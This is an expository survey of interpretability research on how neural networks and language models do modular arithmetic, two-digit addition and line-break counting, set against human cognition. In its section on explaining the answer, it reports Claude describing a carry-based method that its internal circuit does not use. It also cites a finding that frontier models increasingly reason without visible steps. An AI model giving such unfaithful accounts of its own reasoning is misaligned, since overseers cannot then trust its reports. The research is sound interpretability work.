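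Nguyen kept the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues and changed only the task. The network memorised its 3,763 training pairs by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the same trained network twice, once with the numbers in ordinary order and once with them in order of their discrete logarithms. The Gini coefficient in this comparison is 0 when strength is spread evenly over all frequencies and near 1 when it is confined to a few.

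| | Ordinary order | Discrete-logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | none | 4 (2, 8, 47 and 56) |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 (96.9%) |

Maps of single neurons' activity changed from apparent noise to regular diagonal stripes, the pattern made by a wave in the sum of the two logarithms. The network multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms, and it uses rotation to do the addition. Nguyen found sparse spectra of this kind, each with four to seven key frequencies, for ten primes between 59 and 113. For the prime 113, about 80% of training runs from different random starting points produced this mechanism.

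In hindsight, this result is almost inevitable, because the network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, and the multiplication table modulo 113 for the numbers 1 to 112 is the addition table modulo 112 with its symbols rearranged. Since the network isn't given the usual order of the numbers, the two tasks are equivalent for it, and if it adds by rotation, it should multiply by rotation too.

Nguyen's study reports no ablations of the four frequencies, so its evidence includes no interventions. Removing frequency 47 would be a sharp test of the account. Frequency 47 is the only odd one of the four, and even frequencies give the same value to any two numbers whose logarithms differ by 56. Modulo 113, two such numbers are negatives of each other, such as 7 and 106. If the account is right, the network without frequency 47 should be unable to choose between the right product and its negative,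 but should still rule out most other answers.

Modulo 15, both 3 × 4 and 3 × 14 give 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone, and no single logarithm covers the whole multiplication table. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165, which has the same problem. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by the largest factor each shares with 165, and reordered each class separately. After this reordering, a minority of the available frequencies made up more than 94% of the embedding's strength in every class large enough to analyse.

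A mechanism can therefore look unintelligible only because researchers are viewing it in the wrong coordinates. The reordering was convincing because Nguyen took it from number theory rather than trying arrangements until a pattern appeared. Most tasks have no such theory. For polynomials that don't factor into simpler ones, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* found no clear Fourier pattern. Nobody yet knows whether those networks have no simple mechanism or researchers just haven't found the right way to order the numbers.

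### A known method that people don't use

The networks use mathematics that was already known. Fourier analysis dates from the early nineteenth century, and mathematicians were publishing tables of discrete logarithms by 1839. Engineers multiplied by rotation for generations, using circular slide rules that add logarithms as angles. Mathematicians could therefore recognise the networks' method as soon as researchers described it.

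To find 50 + 70 modulo 113, a person adds the numbers to get 120 and then subtracts 113. The network instead scores all 113 candidate answers at once on five dials, without forming 120, carrying digits or comparing a total with the modulus. Even someone who counts hours around a clock face uses only one dial, with neighbouring numbers side by side. Larger models trained on ordinary text also place numbers partly on circles, in a helix described in the next section.

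People and these networks differ most clearly in which tasks are difficult for them. People learn to add before they multiply, and most find 50 × 70 modulo 113 much harder than 50 + 70. For these networks, the two tasks differ only in how the numbers are labelled. Shuffling the 113 symbols before training would make no difference to the network, but a person would have to memorise a meaningless table.

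## Two-digit addition in language models

A language model learns to add by predicting text, without being programmed to do so. Its training text includes price lists, timetables, homework and bank statements, and its loss is lower if it gives a high probability to "95" after "36+59=". The networks in the previous section were trained only on an addition table written in arbitrary symbols, whereas the sums in a language model's training text are scattered among unrelated material and use numbers written by people who count in tens.

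There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a large model could memorise them all. It could also learn the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens, which its training text explains many times. Researchers who looked inside several models found a different mechanism, which they have described in three different ways.

### Attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a language model computes a single sum. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one output.

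Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers. It uses 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the method adds a correction wherever the replacement's activity differs from Claude's, and it copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. It then calculates how strongly each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and each possible output. The researchers discard the weak links and group similar features by hand.

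The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. The researchers test it by suppressing or swapping groups of features in Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and those graphs still capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

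### Two paths to 95

Addition suits this method because researchers can check exactly what each feature responds to. Lindsey and colleagues measured each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums and plotted it on a square, with one of the two added numbers on each axis. A feature that depends on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid.

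For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run side by side:

- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding those two endings. That feature activates another for a sum ending in 5.

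Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is enough to select 95 over 85 or 105. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. No feature in the published graph represents the 1 that a schoolchild carries from 6 + 9 = 15. A separate carry is unnecessary because the estimate is of the whole sum, which already includes the carried 1.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a table, and the entry for 6 and 9 resembles a fact that most adults know by heart. There is a mathematical reason for having them. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If a single feature had to detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two last digits, it would have to be active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Swapping the second digits gives 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, which contain the same four contributions,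 so the feature would also be active for at least one of those, even though they end in 4 and 6. An intermediate step with features for particular pairs of digits avoids this problem.

Interventions by the same team supported the division into two paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude's answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. The pattern did not hold exactly, since suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

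### The same feature in astronomical tables and citations

The model also uses the circuit in text without a plus sign, which suggests that the circuit does more than store answers to written sums. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary documents for places where the 6-and-9 feature was active, and found one in a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. One period in the table began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end of the period, at minute 45.

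The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a list of references in a scientific text, just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959, which here gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 is 18.

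The feature can also contribute to a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the output 9, but they also activate later features that lead to 27 when a multiplication follows. In all these cases, the model first has to recognise that it should add and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how it does this.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three openly available models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of 10,000 addition problems, respectively. All three models receive a number such as 59 as a single token, which does not directly show the digits 5 and 9.

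The models have nevertheless learned the decimal pattern. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activity across the numbers showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a component that rises steadily with the number's size. The wave that repeats every 10 numbers and the steady rise together make a helix, like a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn. Height on the staircase gives the number's size, and numbers ending in 6 are directly above one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with four periods T (2, 5, 10 and 100) that share a single height, so each number a has nine coordinates: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period.

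To test whether the model uses this helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum, saved its activity at the first number, and inserted that activity into a run on a different sum. This raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.34 on average at the most effective layer. Inserting only the helix fitted to that activity raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable coordinates.

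Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into a score for each answer. They identify this as the Clock algorithm, the rotation method from modular addition. As a further test, they selected 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, and replaced the input to each with a fitted combination of lines and waves. The neurons then gave about 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs.

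Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model represents the two numbers as helices and produces a helix for their sum, but they could not isolate the step between, the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the Clock method. Their evidence would also fit another way of computing the sum's helix, such as the Pizza method.

An idealised helix, with the four periods weighted equally and the height left out, shows which mistakes to expect. The table gives its scores for some candidate answers to 36 + 59.

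| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.8 |

The highest-ranked wrong answers after 195 are 185 and 205. Claude's two paths would also produce an error of ten if the estimate landed in the wrong ten, giving 85 instead of 95, for example, as a person would after forgetting to carry. The highest-ranked wrong answers in the modulo-113 network were nothing like human mistakes. A language model can make human-looking mistakes without carrying because its periods come from the decimal numbers in its training text.

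### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion from some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the smaller Llama model, they identified the important components by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem. When they kept only those components and set the rest to their average activity, the resulting circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough in each of the later MLP layers.

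Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, or heuristic. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are equal. Each rule is compatible with many answers, but the correct one, 158, gets the highest total score because many rules each raise it slightly.

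Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that most activated a neuron and the problems the rule covers, which is a fairly loose standard. Experiments that removed neurons provide stronger support. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. For a given problem, removing neurons whose rules applied to it lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

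When Llama answered incorrectly, more neurons on average had rules that matched the problem than when it answered correctly, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score by less.

The rules also developed differently from the circuits in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and found that the final set of rules built up gradually. They found no earlier method that the rules replaced, at least from the first copy that could do arithmetic well. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared three Llama 3 models on arithmetic written in symbols, words and code, and reported that neurons mostly kept the same kind of rule across the three formats, though less consistently for division.

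### One mechanism at different levels

The helix and the heuristics are largely two descriptions of the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the input that a neuron receives before its activation function, and Nikankin and colleagues classified its activity afterwards. The activation function suppresses low values, leaving only the peaks of the wave. A wave with a period of 10 then becomes a rule about the last digit of the sum, and a wave with a period of 100 becomes a rule about a range of sums. Claude's features for "ends in 5" and "near 92" are rules of these two kinds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for Claude's features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found neurons for both the ones digit and the tens digit of the sum.

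Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to combining the accounts in one circuit. They found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2% of that layer's MLP, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%, and most of those losses were on sums of two large numbers.

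The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron is active for certain sums, like a heuristic, and its output is an arrow on that group's dial. The arrows add up to a single arrow that points to the sum's position on the dial. Two of the neurons respond only to whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model's probability spread to the neighbouring numbers, as the table of scores above would suggest.

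Llama also uses addition to answer questions about months. When asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle for this calculation. Feucht and colleagues showed that the model computes this total by copying activity from the month question into an unrelated sum, which made the model output 14. Sometimes it output 114, which periods that divide 100 cannot distinguish from 14. For month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the copied activity still gave the right total in 63% of cases, so the error was often in converting the total to a month. Llama uses the same neurons for weekdays and hours.

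These experiments explain part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Rotation requires multiplication, and each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, each factor responded to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In plain sums, however, both factors responded to both numbers. The finding covers one layer of one model, and GPT-J's neurons have no such multiplication.

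There is still some disagreement over whether this is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues described an unordered combination of unrelated rules. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats Llama's circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, but stresses that it has many interacting parts. "Unordered" describes the 28 neurons reasonably well, since they all work in the same layer, but they are related because neurons with different periods handle different parts of one calculation. Neither account is complete. Some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit neatly into waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several.

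### Looking for the carry

Claude's graph contains no carry, but it leaves out most of the computation, so language models may still carry. Several researchers have looked for a carry directly. The obvious test uses two sums, such as 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model stores the carry somewhere, copying that part of its activity from the second sum into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

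In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. A standard search for a single direction that holds the carry did not work reliably. A slightly more flexible search found a candidate that passed the test well, but when they mapped what it did, they found two perpendicular directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other moved the answer up or down by ten. The search had connected these directions, but there was no sign that the model itself connects them. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. With the same method, they could even make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten.

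The model might have compensated for the loss, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, the experiment weakens a common form of evidence. The search can build a connection that the model lacks, and an intervention can then change the output exactly as an explanation predicts. Checking what happens when the supposed part is removed gives some protection against this error.

Results for longer sums are similar. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied the open model Olmo-3-7B. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activity with probes. But in 64 pairs of problems where changing one carry should have changed one digit, the best method for changing the carry inside the model produced the whole predicted answer in only 12.5% of cases. Copying activity from one problem to the other, at the place Dalton chose, never produced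 it. Dalton notes that the interventions may have been in the wrong place, or that the carry may be spread out in a form they could not control.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes most of the errors it examined to wrong carries. It assumes that the model adds each pair of digits correctly, so it counts a digit that is one too low as a missed carry. But an estimate of the sum that falls in the wrong ten would cause the same error, so these errors do not show whether the model carries or estimates. Information about carries is clearly present in these models, but nobody has shown that they use it as a separate step when they answer directly.

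### How people add

People also have separate ways of handling approximate and exact numbers. In *Two Mental Calculation Systems* (1991), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with severe brain damage who couldn't tell whether 2 + 2 made 3 or 4, but knew that it could not make 9. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught Russian-English bilinguals sets of new sums, each in one language. The volunteers were later slower to pick the exact answer in the language they had not trained in, but the language made no difference when they only had to pick the closest estimate. Brain scans showed more activity in both parietal lobes during estimation, and more in a left frontal area associated with language during exact calculation.

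Claude's combination of a rough size with an exact digit therefore resembles human arithmetic, as does its use of single-digit facts, but it puts these parts together differently from schoolbook addition. A person using the schoolbook method adds the ones before the tens and has to remember any carried 1 in between. Adults are slower and make more mistakes on sums with a carry. They may use a rough estimate to reject an implausible answer, such as 36 + 59 = 62, whereas Claude uses its estimate to produce the tens digit.

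Schoolbook addition is only one of the methods people use. To add 36 and 59, many would work out 36 + 60 and take away 1. Reaction times, brain injuries and scans can show that people have two systems, but researchers can't use them to trace a single sum from neuron to neuron, as attribution graphs are meant to do for a model. A person's rough sense of size might contribute to the exact answer in ways that nobody has detected. The evidence that Claude's circuit differs from the school method is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it differs from whatever the brain does during a quick mental sum.

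### Explaining the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. Claude described the schoolbook method: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The researchers computed the graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to answer and to explain in different ways. Its training text contains many human explanations of how to add, and it learns to produce similar ones. No text describes the steps Claude itself uses, which developed because they lowered the loss on the answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, says the model has to learn mental arithmetic without hints from human explanations. To explain its addition truthfully, the model would have to detect its own intermediate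 steps and put them into words, and learning to predict human explanations does little to train that ability.

The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. A model can use steps it writes before the answer, because it can read them while it works out the rest. In Dalton's experiments, the fully trained version of Olmo was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only the answer. Blocking its attention to the written carries changed its later predictions more than blocking comparable random passages. Olmo can therefore depend on a carry it has written down, even though researchers could not reliably control one inside the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

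People also misreport their reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many examples, including a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes it, so an onlooker would give the same explanation. Claude's reply fits this description closely, since it is what an onlooker would say about a person who had added 36 and 59.

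The comparison is weaker for arithmetic done in steps. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are holding in mind while working, which would include a carried 1. Quick shortcuts are harder to report. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children began answering too fast to have done the sums but still said that they had added and subtracted. They could usually describe the shortcut within a few more problems. Lindsey and colleagues report only one such exchange with Claude, and nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku can learn to describe its two paths as the children learned to describe their shortcut.

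## Counting characters to end a line of text

Many emails, court rulings and code files have lines of limited width, with a new line starting whenever the next word would go past the limit. Predicting these line breaks lowers a language model's loss. But the breaks depend on how the text fits on a page, and the model receives only a series of tokens. Nothing about the token for "called" shows how many characters it takes up.

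### Four quantities

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. One of their test passages has lines of up to 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", and four quantities determine whether it fits:

- **Characters so far:** 42.
- **Line width:** 50.
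- **Room left:** 50 − 42 = 8.
- **Length of the next word:** 10, including the space before "aluminum" and the full stop after it.

The word needs 10 characters and there is room for 8, so the line ends. In a second version of the passage, the element has atomic number 50, so the next word is "tin", which needs only 5 characters and stays on the line.

The model also has to infer the line width. If a line has 49 characters and the next one starts with "the", the limit is at least 49 and less than 53. Further lines narrow the range.

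People rarely calculate any of this. Someone writing a birthday card can see how much room is left. Typists were often looking at the text they were copying, so typewriters rang a bell a few characters before the margin, and the typist then judged whether the next word would fit.

To test Claude, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

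### A curve through six dimensions

The researchers began with an attribution graph, the method that revealed Claude's two paths for addition. At the word "called", the graph contained one feature that is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters so far, and another for about 45 to 65. They found ten such features, which together cover every count up to 150. Two or three features are active at a time, and those for higher counts cover wider ranges.

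The features' ranges overlapped, which suggested that each feature represented part of something continuous. The researchers therefore averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150, and looked for the directions in which these 150 averages differ most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. In the space spanned by these directions, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve, which the researchers call a manifold. From some angles it resembles the helix that other language models use for numbers. Each of the ten features corresponds to one stretch of the curve.

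Claude represents the count along a curve, but a weighted sum of its activity still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Similarly, height rises steadily from step to step on a spiral staircase. A probe alone would therefore have been misleading, because the count might seem to lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues had tried to work out the mechanism with probes and interventions before looking at features, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

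### Why a curve works better than a line

The simplest way to store a count would be as a distance along one direction, with 75 halfway to 150. Networks handle very large values badly, so suppose that no point can be more than 1 from the origin. Neighbouring counts are then 1/150 apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse 42 with 43.

A dial with 200 marks, like the dials for modular addition, places every count at distance 1 from the centre and neighbouring counts 0.031 apart. Adding a second dial with only 40 marks, and shrinking both so that the four coordinates together still have length 1, places neighbours 0.11 apart, about 17 times as far as on the line. Counts that are 40 apart share a position on the second dial, but the first dial separates them. Giving each count its own direction would separate neighbours even better, but would require 150 directions. Claude's six directions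 are a compromise between separating neighbours and using few directions.

The dials also let an attention head compare two counts. The head scores a match by multiplying the corresponding coordinates of a query and a key and adding up the products. On the line, this score is just the count times the width. On the dials, the score is highest when the two positions coincide, and the head's weights can turn one of the positions first. In this table, the head turns the count forward by five characters before comparing it with the width.

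| Characters so far | Width | Room left | Score on the line | Score on the dials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 50 | 28 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 72 | 100 | 28 | 0.32 | −0.07 |

On the line, the fourth row scores higher than the first even though it is much further from the edge, whereas the score on the dials depends only on the room left.

As a side effect, the dials make the score rise again for counts that are far apart. With no turn, two counts score −0.10 when they are 20 apart but 0.65 when they are 40 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a fainter version of this rebound in Claude and call it ringing. They showed that it appears whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. Ringing does little harm in an attention head, because most of the attention goes to the highest score.

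### Estimating the count

Claude estimates the number of characters from the number of tokens and their typical length, rather than counting characters one by one. Attention heads in the first two layers make this estimate, and they affect the result about four times as much as the MLP layers do.

Gurnee and colleagues describe one head that, for about the first four tokens of a line, attends to the newline token that ended the previous line and adds activity representing a count between 5 and 20. Later in the line, it attends to recent tokens instead and adds activity representing a count of about 40, the total for eight tokens of five characters each. It then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads switch at different points in the line. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads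 across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The estimate is still approximate. Probes that chose among the 150 possible counts at this stage were typically off by about five characters, though later layers make it more precise.

This kind of estimate also doesn't help much with counting letters on request. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on letter counting and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer almost every time, usually 1. A person counts the characters in a line and the letters in a word the same way, but an estimate based on token lengths contains no information about which letters are in a token.

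### Sensing the edge

Each newline token carries a representation of the width of the line it ended. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare this width with the current character count. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths never exceeds about 0.25, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity rises to almost 1 after a boundary head applies its query and key weights. These weights rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, as in the example with the dials. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when only a few characters are left, whatever the line width.

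A single head is not precise enough, because one of these heads gives much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted that there had to be others, and found them. Three heads in the same layer respond most strongly at different distances from the edge of the line, and their combined output spaces the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly along a curve in two dimensions.

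The last step compares the room left on the line with the length of the predicted next word. Late in the model, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so neither interferes with the other. A weighted sum, in effect the word's length minus the room left, is then enough to decide whether to end the line. For "aluminum" it is 10 − 8 = 2, so the line should end, and for "tin" it is 5 − 8 = −3, so the line should continue. When the researchers applied a flat boundary of this kind to real text, a random line ending scored higher than a random point within a line 91% of the time.

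The researchers did not work out how Claude combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Claude does not seem to add up the probabilities of all the words that are too long to fit and give the total to the newline, although one might expect it to.

### Interventions and illusions

Removing the six directions that hold the count raised Claude's loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. Removing six random directions did not have this effect. In the aluminum passage, the researchers also replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts. Making this change in only those six directions was enough to change whether Claude ended the line. Changing the two directions for the room left on the line could also do this.

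The researchers then used their understanding of the mechanism to design inputs that would disrupt it. Some of the heads that find the previous newline also attend to the characters @@. In files that list changes to program code, the position of the text after this marker can depend on counting from the marker. Inserting @@ into the aluminum passage divided these heads' attention between the marker and the newline, and disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break.

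To see whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. Most pairs lowered that probability moderately, but the newline remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and nearly all of these were symbols used in code, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline generally changed the prediction more.

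The @@ marker also caused errors when Claude compared the lengths of two pieces of text directly. If the text after the marker was by itself longer than the other piece, Claude correctly picked the other piece as shorter, as it would if its count restarted at the marker.

Gurnee and colleagues call these inputs visual illusions, after drawings in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. In both cases, a usually informative cue becomes misleading in an unusual setting. The researchers don't claim the causes are the same. Two @ signs would not mislead a person judging whether a word fits before the margin.

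### The same structure in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained probes at every layer to predict the count. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation among the average activities for different counts lies in three directions.

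| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² of that probe | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of the models have a smooth, ordered curve like the one the original study found in Claude. However, Claude's count was already easy to read after its first layers, while none of these models had its best probe in the first two layers. Most of them also needed only three directions, compared with six for Claude.

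Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. In text with a fixed width of 150 characters, the characters so far and the room left always add up to 150, so a probe can't show which of the two a model represents.

A model can also predict line breaks poorly even when a probe can read the count from its activity. Probes read the count almost equally well from the two Pythia models, but the smaller model predicted 36.1% of the breaks and the larger one 63.8%. GPT-2 did badly at every size, and its largest version predicted only 19.7% of them, though it is bigger than either Pythia model. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matter more than size, which is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different data.

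Their evidence is correlational. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B by removing the three directions along which its average activity varied most between character counts. In text 150 characters wide, this raised the average error in placing a line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. So Llama, like Claude, depends on a small set of directions that represent the count.

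Whether it depends on the curve's exact shape is less clear. Todd and colleagues trained small additions to Llama's early layers to bring its activity closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. They compared this with training towards other targets, using lines of up to 300 characters.

| Training | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Ordinary training on the text | 4.6 |
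| Match a helix | 7.3 |
| Match the count along one direction | 7.9 |
| Match a helix in random directions | 10.6 |

The helix helped only slightly more than a plain count along one direction. This doesn't prove that a straight line would be enough, since a model trained on one direction can keep its curve in the others. But when the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere. The helix may also be partly a result of the test, since it makes one turn every 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines used to find it, and fits poorly when the counts go up to 300.

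A larger model has a closer match to the comparison between count and limit. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded at different distances from the end of the sentence. When the same heads processed random strings of characters, the curves for position and target length lined up as they do in Claude, with the same ringing.

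In one test, the model read two strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and then had to predict where a third would end. The researchers replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length. The heads' characteristic output also appeared near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku, though the researchers picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them. Two of the three authors had worked on the Claude study, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

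### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare Claude's features with two kinds of nerve cell. A place cell is active when an animal is in one area, so a set of them can mark positions along a track, much as the ten count features mark positions along a line. A boundary cell is active when the animal is a certain distance from a wall, like the features that respond to the room left on the line. The count features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as human and animal number sense becomes less precise for larger numbers.

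The resemblance to place cells may come partly from the tool used to find Claude's features. Place cells are physical cells that researchers can record one at a time, whereas Claude's features come from a second network trained to describe Claude's activity with only a few features at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined a common tool of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* It can represent a curve either with a small group of features that each help describe the whole curve or with many features that each cover a short stretch, and in practice it produced an untidy mixture of the two. Gurnee and colleagues reply that feature sets of different sizes divided Claude's curve in very similar ways, but those sets all came from the same type of training and could share a bias. The curve itself is safer evidence because Gurnee and colleagues also found it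 by averaging Claude's activity directly.

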